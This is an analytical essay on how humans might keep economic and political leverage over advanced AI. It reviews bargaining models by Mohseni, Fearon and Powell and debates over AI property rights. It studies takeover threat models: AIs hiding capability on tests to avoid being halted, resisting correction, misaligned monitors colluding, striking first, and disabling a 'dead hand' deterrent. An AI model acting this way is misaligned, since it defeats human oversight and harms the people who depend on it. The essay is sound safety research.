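An AI that does not care about humans could take everything and produce *κθ* without their help. If it leaves them a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, the fraction of its output that depends on humans. Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is greater than *n*. Exchange can benefit both sides only if

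*θ* < 1 − max(*m*, *n*).

If resources become three times as productive in human hands, humans need a third of them, and exchange can work until the AI could produce two thirds of its output without human help. If resources become 1,000 times as productive and keeping humans at work takes 5% of them, exchange can work until the AI could produce 95% of its output alone. Mohseni points out that greater capability doesn't by itself change this condition. It raises the AI's output with and without human help in the same proportion, so the AI would still lose the same fraction of its output by doing without humans.

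At full independence, *θ* is 1 and there is nothing left to exchange. Humans with thousandfold productivity still need only 0.1% of all resources, but leaving them that share would reduce the AI's output by 0.1% and bring it nothing in return. An AI that does not care about humans and would lose nothing by refusing has no reason to leave them any resources, however little they ask for.

The other source of leverage is *γ*, the fraction of its potential output that an AI would lose in a breakdown. The AI will give up a share smaller than *γ* to avoid one. A fully independent, uncaring AI therefore accepts a deal that leaves humans better off than before AI only if *γ* is greater than *n*. With thousandfold productivity, humans would need to be able to impose a loss of more than 0.1%. If they could destroy 10 units of output when the AI could produce 1,000, they would have ten times the leverage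 they needed. If the AI could later produce 100,000 units and humans could still destroy only 10, they would have a tenth of the leverage they needed. Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests only on such losses as a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without humans.

Even when a deal could benefit both sides, the AI may have enough bargaining power to keep the gains. If it has all the bargaining power, humans get the larger of two amounts: what they would have if bargaining failed, and what it takes to keep them working. Suppose an AI can produce nothing without humans, but humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. If productivity triples and a 5% share is enough to keep humans working, they end up with half of what they had before AI. Although the AI depends on them completely, it can offer them just enough to accept.

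Mohseni solved the model at 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible at 62.3% of them, but the bargain that an uncaring AI would strike left both sides better off at only 36.8%. The difference comes from bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

He also follows an imagined transition in which AI capability rises a thousandfold, along with the AI's independence, its bargaining power, and what humans would lose in a breakdown. Exchange leaves humans below their pre-AI level from 27% of the way through, when the AI could still produce only about a third of its output without them. A fairer division could have kept them from falling below that level until 63% of the way through.

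Competition among AI systems would help humans only up to a point. If several systems wanted to work with humans, they would bid up the human share until the winner gained nothing, but no system would offer more than 1 − *θ*. The argument from comparative advantage has the same limit. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that Smith's argument requires human work to be worth more than the share humans need, and that people receive the value of their work only if the AI can't get the same work from others.

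### Whether human work stays valuable enough

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a good reason to expect independence to rise. It models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Total output eventually becomes proportional to computing power plus human labour, with each worker counted as the computing power needed to replace them. Wages can't rise above the value of that computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as total computing power grows.

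Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. If replacing each of eight billion people took 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, human work would make up less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the economy.

This does not quite establish Mohseni's conclusion. In Restrepo's economy, human work keeps its value because it saves scarce computing power, so independence approaches 1 without reaching it. The share of resources that humans need may also be falling. If the economy becomes a million times larger and everything people consume becomes a million times easier to produce, a millionth of the total is enough for them, and work worth two millionths would pay for it.

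The condition for exchange is then that people can earn enough to pay for their old standard of living. This condition can hold even if labour's share of income falls to almost nothing. Wages could still become too low if the prices of land and energy rose faster than wages, or if keeping people at work cost more than the work was worth.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once humans have neither kind of leverage, only alignment can make the AI agree to keep them at their pre-AI level. An AI with all the bargaining power will do so only if its alignment exceeds

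*κ* / (*κ* + *v*),

where *v* is the value to humans of a little more of the resources when they are at that level. In Mohseni's functional form, *v* is *s*/e. If capability is 1,000 and resources are only three times as productive in human hands, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.999. It would have to give the human payoff almost a thousand times as much weight as its own goal. These numbers depend on the units of the two payoffs, so 0.999 has no meaning outside the model.

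Richer people also need fewer resources to be satisfied, and the formula accounts for this. If human productivity and AI capability are both 1,000, the required alignment falls to about 0.73, and it stays there if the two keep rising together. If capability then rises to a million while productivity stays at 1,000, the required alignment rises again to more than 0.999. It therefore depends on whether the AI finds new uses for resources faster than humans find ways to live well on less.

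The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. This premise is that as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value to humans of the unit that restores their old standard of living. Under this premise, about 42% of the 16,384 combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, but none did when he solved the model again assuming that the value of the AI's goal does not grow with capability.

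If each extra unit of resources benefits the AI less than the last, the requirement could become very weak. An AI that had nearly everything it could use would need only a trace of concern for humans to leave them 0.1%. Shulman and Bostrom hope for something close to this when they propose that humans keep 0.01%. Some goals have diminishing returns and others don't, and nobody yet knows which kind future AI systems will have. Mohseni supports the premise with the familiar argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. This shows that an AI with such a goal would want more resources, but not that its use for them grows faster than human needs shrink.

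Besides consumption, people might also value being able to correct an AI. In an extension of the model, *c* is the weight humans put on such control, *ρ* is the probability that they use it to correct the AI, and *g* is the value the AI gets from its goal, between 0 and 1. If nothing humans could buy would make up for losing all control, an AI with all the bargaining power needs an alignment of at least *ρg*/(*ρg* + *c*) to accept this control. If *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, this minimum is about 0.82 when humans have a 90% chance of correcting the AI, and about 0.33 when they have a 10% chance. Better oversight gives the AI more reason to resist, so it must be more aligned to accept it. This requirement remains even if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy.

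On the republican view, an AI that leaves humans well off only because it cares about them is still a master, like the kindly Torvald. If humans can make the AI worse off, they have at least an external check on it, although Schmidt's gunslinger example suggests that this may not be enough to make them free.

### Stopping while there is still time

Humans who expect to lose their leverage might prefer to halt AI development while they can. Mohseni models this as two rounds of bargaining. After the first, humans can halt development and keep the current deal, or let AI become more capable and independent and bargain again. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them. Halting can hurt both sides, since some later division might be better for both than stopping.

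The AI could avoid such a halt by promising that division, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The same problem can lead declining states to start wars.

Moderate alignment does not necessarily help. In an example where capability rises from 2 to 100, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI does not care about them at all, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. At that level, the AI gives humans all the resources in the first round, so they have more to lose by going on. The share falls to 43% at an alignment of 0.99, and to zero at 0.998 and above.

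A binding commitment to a later division of resources would prevent every wasteful halt. But it would have to keep binding a party that might one day be able to outthink its enforcers. The parties would also have to bargain over its terms, so humans could expect better ones if they negotiated early.

Humans would also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such an AI can easily hide its ability and tests often fail to detect this, it gains by doing badly on them. An AI that cares about humans has the same reason to do so if it expects them to benefit from letting it continue. Humans then learn little from the tests just when they need to know how capable the AI is, and hiding ability does not prove that an AI is misaligned. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt should not depend on capability alone. It would help to monitor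 how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still comes from humans.

### Selection among AI variants

AI systems may also become less aligned over time, because people and other AI systems copy some variants and retire others. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave humans a share *a* and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned ones grow faster unless somebody punishes them. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, misaligned variants spread when

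*σq* < *a*.

For example, if aligned variants leave humans 10% of resources, monitors who catch half of the misaligned variants and take 15% from each are too lenient, because the expected penalty is only 7.5%. A variant can also be penalized without an official monitor, since it loses resources if its developer retires it or its customers leave.

AI monitors create a tipping point because misaligned ones will not report each other. Suppose the monitors would impose an expected penalty of 45% if all were aligned, and aligned variants leave humans 30%. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore wants monitors to come from outside the population they watch.

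A small human share is an advantage here. If aligned variants leave humans only 0.1% of resources, an expected penalty just above 0.1% is enough to protect them from misaligned rivals. Even without a penalty, the rivals would gain ground very slowly, so digital minds could stay generous for much longer than if they gave away a larger share. Misaligned variants that began as 1% of the AI population would need about 130 doublings of their resources to reach 99% if aligned variants gave away a tenth of theirs, but about 13,000 if aligned variants gave away a thousandth.

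However, one generous AI would not be enough. If several AI systems care about humans to different degrees, each would prefer that another system provide for them. Mohseni proves that the human share falls to the pre-AI requirement or below if even one system with resources cares too little about humans to give them more than that if it were the only AI. Systems that give grow more slowly than those that don't, until they no longer have enough to give. In his hypothetical transition, the average human payoff drops below its pre-AI level 75% of the way through if the mix of AI variants stays fixed, but only 29% of the way if selection is fast.

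### Which humans have leverage

Humans as a whole could have leverage while most people have none. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the product. To get more, suppliers have to control something the AI can't get elsewhere. A group that owned all the advanced chip factories might have that control, and so might a union that every worker joined.

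Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of the population controls the computing that an AI depends on. This elite stays above its pre-AI level without any alignment until the AI is about 92% independent. To do the same, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is only half independent, and 0.96 when it is 90% independent. This gap depends on his assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a breakdown. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at half independence. The example illustrates the effect of such a disadvantage but doesn't estimate its likely size.

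The total human share of wealth can therefore be a misleading measure of human leverage. Humans might own 10% of the world's wealth and include the only people who can supply chips, but this would protect other humans only if the chip makers used their position to help them.

### Objections and assumptions

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years, and domestic animals are numerous because people keep them. Mohseni answers that in such cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Sheep have fared better, but people control their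 breeding, and few people who hope for a partnership with AI want it to have that kind of control over them.

An AI that does not need humans might leave them alone, and if it can get everything it wants without affecting their resources, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. Mohseni agrees that humans would then stay as well off as before AI, although they and the AI would no longer benefit each other. He expects humans to lose something in practice, because an AI with open-ended goals would want their resources and could outbid them for land and energy. The conclusion that humans end up worse off depends on this competition, so it would be less plausible if most digital minds lived and built elsewhere in the galaxy.

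Another reply is that laws will protect humans whatever AI systems want. Mohseni thinks this protection depends on who enforces the law. If some people control AI as a tool, everyone else depends on how much those people care about them. If AI systems have legal rights and gain from trade with humans, they have a reason to respect the law only while the trade is worth more to them than breaking it. Once humans have lost their leverage, an AI will enforce the law only if it wants to.

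This last step may overstate what humans need. An enforcer that cared about property rules but not about humans would still protect humans, and so would rich digital minds that punished every confiscation because they feared being next. The cost *γ* could then be high even if humans contributed nothing to it. The model treats AI systems as a single party in most of its results, so it provides little evidence about whether they would restrain each other in this way.

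Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, humans have more to lose if bargaining breaks down, and the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce (*γ* falls). All four assumptions are plausible, but some may not hold. For example, a power cut that stops a tenth of all data centres cuts their total output by a tenth whether there are a hundred or a million, so *γ* need not fall if damage spreads through a whole system.

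Greater speed may not bring greater bargaining power either. In the model of alternating offers that Binmore and colleagues describe, the more patient side gets more, and a side that discounts the future twice as heavily as the other gets a third of the gains. If a digital mind lived a thousand times faster than humans and discounted each year of its own experience as much as they do, a month of delay would hurt it far more than them, and humans would get about 99.9% of the gains. This would not help humans once there were no gains to divide, and a digital mind need not be impatient at all.

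### When a falling share weakens humans

In Mohseni's model, bargaining determines the human share of resources. Humans' leverage comes from how much the AI needs them and how much they can harm or hinder it, and neither depends on how much they owned beforehand. People with 0.1% of the world's resources might be secure if they supplied something the AI could not replace, while people with 60% might lose their share if the AI could easily do without them and they could not resist.

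A falling share therefore weakens humans only if their leverage depends on wealth. Wealth could pay for weapons, lawyers, allies or control of a chokepoint. Because *γ* is a fraction of what the AI can produce, a fixed amount of human wealth would buy a smaller and smaller *γ* as the AI economy grew. This is a reason to think the share might matter even when human wealth is rising.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. Suppose humans bargain repeatedly with a fully independent and uncaring AI. They start with 9% of all resources, and in each round they get the largest share the AI would concede, which equals the loss they can impose on it. The share they get in one round can affect the loss they can impose in the next, a feedback that Mohseni's model does not include.

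| Round | Cost is 0.8 times the human share | Cost is 10 times the square of the human share | Cost is always 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 0.34% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

When the cost is proportional to the share, humans lose a fifth of their share in every round, whether they start with 9% or 0.01%. A smaller share buys less protection, but it also leaves less to take, and the two effects cancel out. Humans would keep their whole share if the cost were at least as large. For example, humans who spent 5% of their wealth on deterrence would be safe if each unit they spent could destroy twenty units of AI output. Even while losing a fifth of their share each round, humans would get richer if the economy grew by more than a quarter between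 rounds.

The human share itself matters when protection has economies of scale, as it might if a small army or court system were almost useless. In the column with the square, humans who start just below 10% lose nearly everything, while those who start just above it gain. When the cost does not depend on wealth, as with a chokepoint that humans would control however poor they were, their share settles at the same level wherever it starts.

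Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analyses a similar feedback between two states that divide territory. In each period, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The territory each state holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. If a little more territory greatly improves that chance, the state that starts out weaker gradually loses all or nearly all of its territory through concessions that are each too small to be worth a war. If territory makes less difference, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly even division, so a state that starts with much more territory has to give some of it up.

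Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith argue in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer sides often gain on richer opponents because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The richer side gains on the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. But effort can close only a limited gap. If humans owned 0.01% of the world's resources and spent all of it on defending themselves, digital minds that owned the rest could match that spending with about 0.01% of their own resources.

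## Conflict models and whether property law protects small owners

Humans who saw their bargaining power shrinking could fight while they still had some chance of winning. Whether fighting would be rational depends less on what they own then than on what the other side can credibly promise them for the future.

### Why a declining side may reject a good peace

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they agree on who would probably win, some division of the whole is better for both than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fight anyway. They may disagree about their strength or resolve and have reason to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which at least one side can't credibly promise to keep a deal. This can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything.

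Suppose humans and an AI side share an output of 100 units a year for ten years. A war would destroy a tenth of the output from then on, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 40% chance of winning in the first year but only a 5% chance after that, because the AI side is about to become much stronger. A war at the start would give humans an expected 0.4 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 360 units and the AI side 540. A peace that gave humans 40 units a year and the AI side 60 would leave them with 400 and 600, so both would prefer it.

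The AI side would have no reason to keep this promise. After the first year, humans could expect only 0.05 × 0.9 × 900 = 40.5 units from a war, so the AI side could offer them that much in total for the remaining nine years. Even if it tried to make up for this in advance by giving them the first year's entire output, humans would get 140.5 units in total, much less than the 360 they can expect from fighting, so they fight.

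*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that such a war can break out even if the AI side does not bargain hard later. From the second year on, the AI side can secure 0.95 × 0.9 × 900 = 769.5 units by fighting, and it will never settle for less. Humans can therefore get at most the remaining 130.5 units of later output, or 230.5 units in total if they also get all of the first year's output. Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out when the rise in what one side can secure by force is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Here, the amount the AI side can secure by force rises by 229.5, from 540 to 769.5, while peace would save only 100.

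With these odds, no credible peace exists if war would destroy less than about 20% of output. If war would destroy more than about 72%, the AI side can always offer enough to secure peace. Between those levels, the outcome depends on which side would have the better bargaining position later.

The speed of the decline matters too. If humans' chance of winning fell from 40% to 5% in nine equal steps, nobody would need to fight. The AI side could pay humans just enough each year to keep them from attacking. The payments would start at 67.5 units and fall by 7 each year, to 4.5 in the last. Humans would receive 360 units in total, the same as they could expect from an immediate war, but their share of output would end at 4.5% without any violence or broken promise.

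Fearon stresses that a declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in both Fearon's and Powell's models, the side that is growing stronger prefers peace while it is still growing. They also note that some weak and rising states have gone to war anyway, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think a race to grow until one side is militarily dominant may be more likely than an early attack that would bring heavy losses, but that the dominant side may then be able to coerce the other with little loss. If digital minds were peaceful while they were growing, that would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave afterwards.

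Power can shift suddenly without a shift in wealth. Powell shows that if both sides are patient and the contest has no fixed end, a shift can make war unavoidable when it changes the chance of winning by more than *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of everything, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Handing the air force to AI systems could change the chance of winning by more than 11 points even if humans kept all their property. Powell adds that a side may also fight because guarding against a threat forever would use more resources than trying to remove it once.

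### When wealth decides who can rob whom

A small owner may have protectors when a conflict has more than two sides. James Jordan's *Pillage and Property* (2006) models a world without law in which any group can rob a less powerful group without losing anything. In one version, a group's power equals its total wealth.

Suppose Ann owns half of everything, and Bob and Carl own a quarter each. Ann is rich enough to rob Bob. But she would then own three quarters and could rob Carl too, so Carl has a reason to defend Bob. Together Bob and Carl are as rich as Ann, so the attack fails. An equal split is not stable, because any two could rob the third and share the proceeds.

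Jordan proves that a division is stable in this version only if everyone owns either nothing or a fraction from the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Very small shares can therefore be stable. Humans acting as a single owner could hold 1/8,192 of the world, or about 0.012%, if there were at least thirteen other owners, holding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to a second 1/8,192. But unless one owner has everything, at least two owners must hold the smallest nonzero share, so humans would not be safe as the only small owner. They would need another owner with an equally small share who expected to be robbed after them.

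Growth can upset the balance without any theft. If Ann's business does well and her share rises from 50% to 51%, she is stronger than everyone else combined and can take everything.

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) base their model on strength instead of wealth. Any group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else, but its members can't make binding promises not to turn on each other afterwards. Two parties of unequal strength never form a lasting alliance, because the stronger would eliminate the weaker. Three parties of strength 3, 4 and 5 can form one. None of them is stronger than the other two combined, and no two will eliminate the third, because the weaker of the two would be eliminated next.

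If a party of strength 10 joins them, the three have 12 of the total strength of 22. They can safely eliminate the newcomer, although it is twice as strong as any of them. It can't win them over as allies, because it would outweigh any two of them and could eliminate them later. The strongest party is therefore the only one that doesn't survive, though with a strength of 13 it would have been safe, because it would have outweighed the other three together.

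Even a tiny party can survive in this model by preventing one rival from overpowering another. If two AI blocs have strengths of 100 and 100.5 and humans have a strength of 1, the weaker bloc won't help eliminate humans because it would lose its protection, and the stronger bloc can't eliminate them alone. If the stronger bloc grows to 102, it can eliminate both of the others. Humans would be safe only while the gap between the blocs was smaller than human strength, and humans could do little to keep it that small.

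Both models assume that winning takes no effort and that the stronger side always wins. In real conflicts, the outcome also depends on effort, and poorer sides often put in more of it. Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. In the simplest version of his model, two sides split their resources between producing and fighting, then divide their joint output in proportion to what each spent on fighting. If the poorer side has at least a quarter of all resources, both sides spend the same amount on fighting and get equal incomes. If humans had only 0.01%, they would put everything into fighting, and the richer side would spend about 99 times as much. Humans would still get about 1% of the output, a hundred times their original share of resources.

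This result is more encouraging than it should be, for two reasons. First, the model assumes a conflict over everyone's output, so a small owner can gain a lot and lose very little. In a conflict over human property alone, humans could not gain anything. Second, the model assumes that shares rise only in proportion to effort. If the ratio of the two shares instead rises with the tenth power of the ratio of efforts, so that a small advantage nearly decides the conflict, humans end up with less than a third of what they started with. A war against machines that could disable every human weapon on the first day would be closer to that case.

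### The case that law would protect small owners

In Jordan's model, Carl defends Bob against theft only because Carl could be the next victim. Several writers expect a similar fear among AI systems to protect human property once those systems own most of the world. They expect law to make it unnecessary to fight over each theft.

The economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable machines with choosing a country to retire to. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that retirees, who have few skills to offer, need the locals to respect property but don't need them to share their values. Hanson thinks humans could do well for a long time if machines kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

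In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan interviews Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, who develops this idea. Assadi wants AI systems with lasting goals to have the right to own property and to refuse unpaid work. Assadi doesn't assume that humans will have anything to sell. They might live entirely on rents and dividends.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution to allow it, and Alaskans could not defeat them in a war. He answers that everyone else would realise they might be next, and people who expect to lose their property have less reason to work or invest. Similarly, if AI systems differ in ability, taking humans' property would make the weakest systems that are still useful worry about their own savings, since newer systems will one day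 make them obsolete too.

Filan objects that the useful AI systems could agree on a rule that protects only those who still produce something. Assadi replies that this rule would be bad for anyone who expects to stop being useful but still own things. The reply depends on AI progress continuing after AI systems have replaced human workers. Filan finds that plausible, but points out that designers might make AI systems easier to upgrade than people, and a system that can always catch up would have no reason to expect to become obsolete.

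Assadi thinks the most capable systems would still depend on others even if they knew that nobody would ever replace them. In one example, such systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the first group took human property, the second might go on strike or demand higher pay. Filan answers that the stronger group could seize the weaker group's computers and run copies of itself on them, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn its land into more copies of themselves. Assadi expects that the weaker systems could wreck their hardware first, and that some routine jobs would suit small, cheap models anyway. Neither claims to know how easy it will be to protect computers from sabotage.

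Matthew Barnett, who defends a peaceful decline in human influence, argues that a small human share is hardly worth taking. Suppose that taking human property would add 0.01% to what digital minds own, but might weaken property law so badly that they lose 10%. They should then expect to lose more than they gain if the chance of such damage is greater than one in a thousand. By this argument, a small human share is safer than a large one, because digital minds would gain less by taking it but risk the same damage to the law that protects their own property.

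That calculation treats digital minds as one owner. If a faction with 1% of all wealth took all the human property, it would get the entire gain but bear only about a hundredth of the damage. The theft would be profitable unless the chance of damage was above 10%. Other digital minds would have to catch and punish the faction, and they might not bother over such a small sum unless they took the precedent seriously.

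### Trade as a reason not to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also argue that AI systems should have property rights, but their argument relies on trade. They consider AI systems that have different goals from ours and are too strong for humans to control reliably, but not strong enough to defeat humans without losses. Current law treats such a system as property, and its owner may delete it or change its goals. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and humans who realise this have a reason to strike before it does.

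| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. This result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a legal right not to be deleted, but find that this often fails because it only transfers value from humans to AI systems. Suppose a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make an AI system obey, humans would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. They would also need to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better to leave the AI system alone. Together, these amounts exceed the 3,999 available. A contract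 not to fight would not help either, since the winner of a war could abolish the courts.

Ordinary contracts are easier to enforce. If an AI system agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time and one party doesn't deliver, the other can sue. In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Such trade requires AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own what they earn and sue people who damage it. Salib and Goldstein would not give them an unlimited right to copy themselves, and they leave open whether AI systems should vote.

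The count of 1,667 is a little misleading, because only future trades give either side a reason to stay peaceful, and only if they are worth more than an attack. If an AI system values each trade at least 0.06% less than the one before it, all future trades together are worth no more than 5,000. If both sides know which trade will be the last, attacking becomes better than trading shortly before the end. Each side can foresee this and has a reason to attack earlier, so the commitment problem comes back. Salib and Goldstein avoid it by assuming that nobody knows when trade will end. Even then, mutual attack remains possible in their model, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They hope that giving AI systems rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

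Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence from human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had something to offer each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human work becomes worthless, or if AI systems run short of energy that humans also need to survive. Humans would then have to rely on the fear of precedent that Hanson and Assadi describe, or on goodwill.

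Trade under these rules would also make the human share shrink faster, because AI systems could keep and invest what they earned. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI systems with property rights would end up with all the capital even if everyone respected human property. If he is right, Salib and Goldstein's proposal would make humans safer at first but leave them with almost nothing to bargain with later.

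### Whether the law would still include humans

Ownership is usually an entry in a register that a state or company keeps, and it protects the owner only as far as it is enforced. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law under superintelligence to writing a claim of ownership in crayon and waving it at the sea. The comparison may hold for one all-powerful AI system that has no use for law, but it is less convincing for a large population of digital minds that trade with each other, because they would need some way to settle who owned what.

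Digital minds could have a law that protects small owners but exclude humans from it. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to coordinate at some point to take human property while respecting their own, and says this has often happened to groups that had wealth but little power. Alaska may therefore be the wrong comparison, because a Californian could easily have been born in Alaska or move there, but a digital mind will never be human. If the line between humans and digital minds is sharp enough, digital minds can take human property without setting a precedent that threatens their own.

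Digital minds could also draw distinctions among themselves, for example between old and new models, or between those that run on one company's hardware and those that don't. A mind that saw others use a convenient distinction to justify theft might reasonably expect them to find another. So the fear of precedent is probably stronger where digital minds are varied and replace one another quickly than where most are copies that expect to remain dominant.

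Mowshowitz agrees with Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that as humans' share of capital falls towards zero, their share of the capacity for violence will too, and they will then lose control of the state. Beren Millidge instead expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power, and thinks governments may hand out a large surplus to people who no longer take part in the economy. These two views could be right about different periods. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, but that it would be charity once people have no leverage.

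### Losses that break no law

Humans could lose much of what they have even if courts enforced every rule. Suppose the market value of a family's plot rises to 20 million dollars because a data centre could use the land profitably. A 2% land tax would cost the family 400,000 dollars a year. If that is more than its income, the family has to sell. It gets the full price and pays the same tax rate as everyone else, so this is not expropriation in the usual sense. But the family may be unable to buy a similar home, because demand for data centres has raised land prices everywhere else too.

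Energy could become unaffordable in the same way. If human incomes rose a hundredfold and the price of energy a thousandfold, people who spent the same share of their income on energy could buy only a tenth as much of it. Millidge lists being priced out of key resources such as energy among the factors that could decide whether humanity survives in the long term. Neither Assadi's argument nor Barnett's rules this out, because digital minds that outbid humans would set no precedent for theft and would pay for everything they took.

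Owners can also lose control without losing their shares. In Millidge's view, the information advantage that lets managers keep some of the new wealth also weakens investors' control, and investors who own a little of everything can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. An AI-run company might legally reinvest all its profits for centuries without paying its human shareholders a dividend.

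Humans might also agree to bad bargains. Most legal systems restrict contracts with children, because adults understand the world better and can easily change what a child wants. If digital minds had a similar advantage over human adults, many people might willingly sell their land and regret it later. Preventing this would require paternalism that many adults would resent, and it would give those appointed as their guardians considerable power over them.

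Giving people rights to particular things instead of money would help with these losses. If eight billion people each had a right to 10 kilowatts of power, somewhat more than the average American uses now, the total would be about 0.05% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Laws could similarly exempt homes from land tax. Whoever ran the grid and collected the taxes would have to respect these rights even when other users offered to pay far more.

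### Protections that need no large share

A constitution could protect human property from ordinary majorities. In the United States, three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Humans could have a similar veto over any change to their basic rights. Using a veto requires no resources, so an owner of 0.01% of the world's resources can hold one as easily as an owner of half.

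Such a veto would depend on judges who strike down forbidden laws and officials who obey the judges. If nearly all the judges and officials were digital minds, humans would again be relying on the majority's willingness to follow its own rules. The constitution would also have to define who counts as human. Filan would count a digital copy of a human mind as human. Somebody could then make a billion copies that voted to give up the veto, but a narrower definition might strip people of their rights if they moved their minds to a computer.

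Treaty bots, the AI enforcers that Bostrom and Shulman describe, could make promises bind even after the balance of power has changed. In the ten-year example, breaking the promise of 40 units a year would save the AI side 319.5 units over the last nine years. A bot could prevent this if it could impose a larger expected loss, but that would be difficult because the loss would have to exceed a third of all output in those years. If the promise concerned only 0.01% of output, the bot would need to threaten a loss only slightly larger than that. A small human share is therefore much easier to guarantee, provided that the bot itself survives.

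To survive, the bot would have to keep up with the minds it restrained. The treaty could give it a fixed percentage of all computing power, so that it grew with the economy. Somebody would still have to decide when to upgrade it, and whoever controlled the upgrades could weaken it. Bostrom and Shulman also think AI may be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. Humans would have to negotiate the treaty themselves, preferably early.

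Early terms are worth little if they are only promises, so they need to change what each side will be able to do later. Fearon notes that a rising state may give up some sources of its new strength to avoid a preventive attack, and that European powers sometimes allowed each other compensating gains for this reason. AI systems, or the companies that own them, could similarly let humans keep control of some chip factories and power stations. This would help only if humans could guard those assets and the assets still mattered when the AI economy was a thousand times larger.

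Salib and Goldstein suggest making AI property rights conditional. Courts would enforce an AI system's contracts only if it didn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. Human courts could enforce this condition while AI systems needed them, but the threat of withholding enforcement would no longer deter digital minds once they had courts of their own.

Early agreement on who owns resources matters more in space than anywhere on Earth. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most future resources are in space, even counting only the Solar System, and that existing property arrangements don't provide a stable framework for them. A society free to claim these resources might quickly outgrow all others and leave them powerless in a conflict. A treaty that protected every human home but left the rest of the Solar System to whoever arrived first would not prevent the kind of rapid shift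 in power that Powell describes.

Humans could also try to deter an attack by ensuring that the attacker would lose too much. In Fearon's model, a declining side would have no reason to fight now if it could commit itself to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources AI systems value if they seized power. It would work without courts or continued human resolve. But a false alarm could set it off, and AI systems would have a strong reason to find and disable it before humans noticed. Human safety would also depend on a machine that nobody could overrule.

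## Historical cases of groups that lost economic weight

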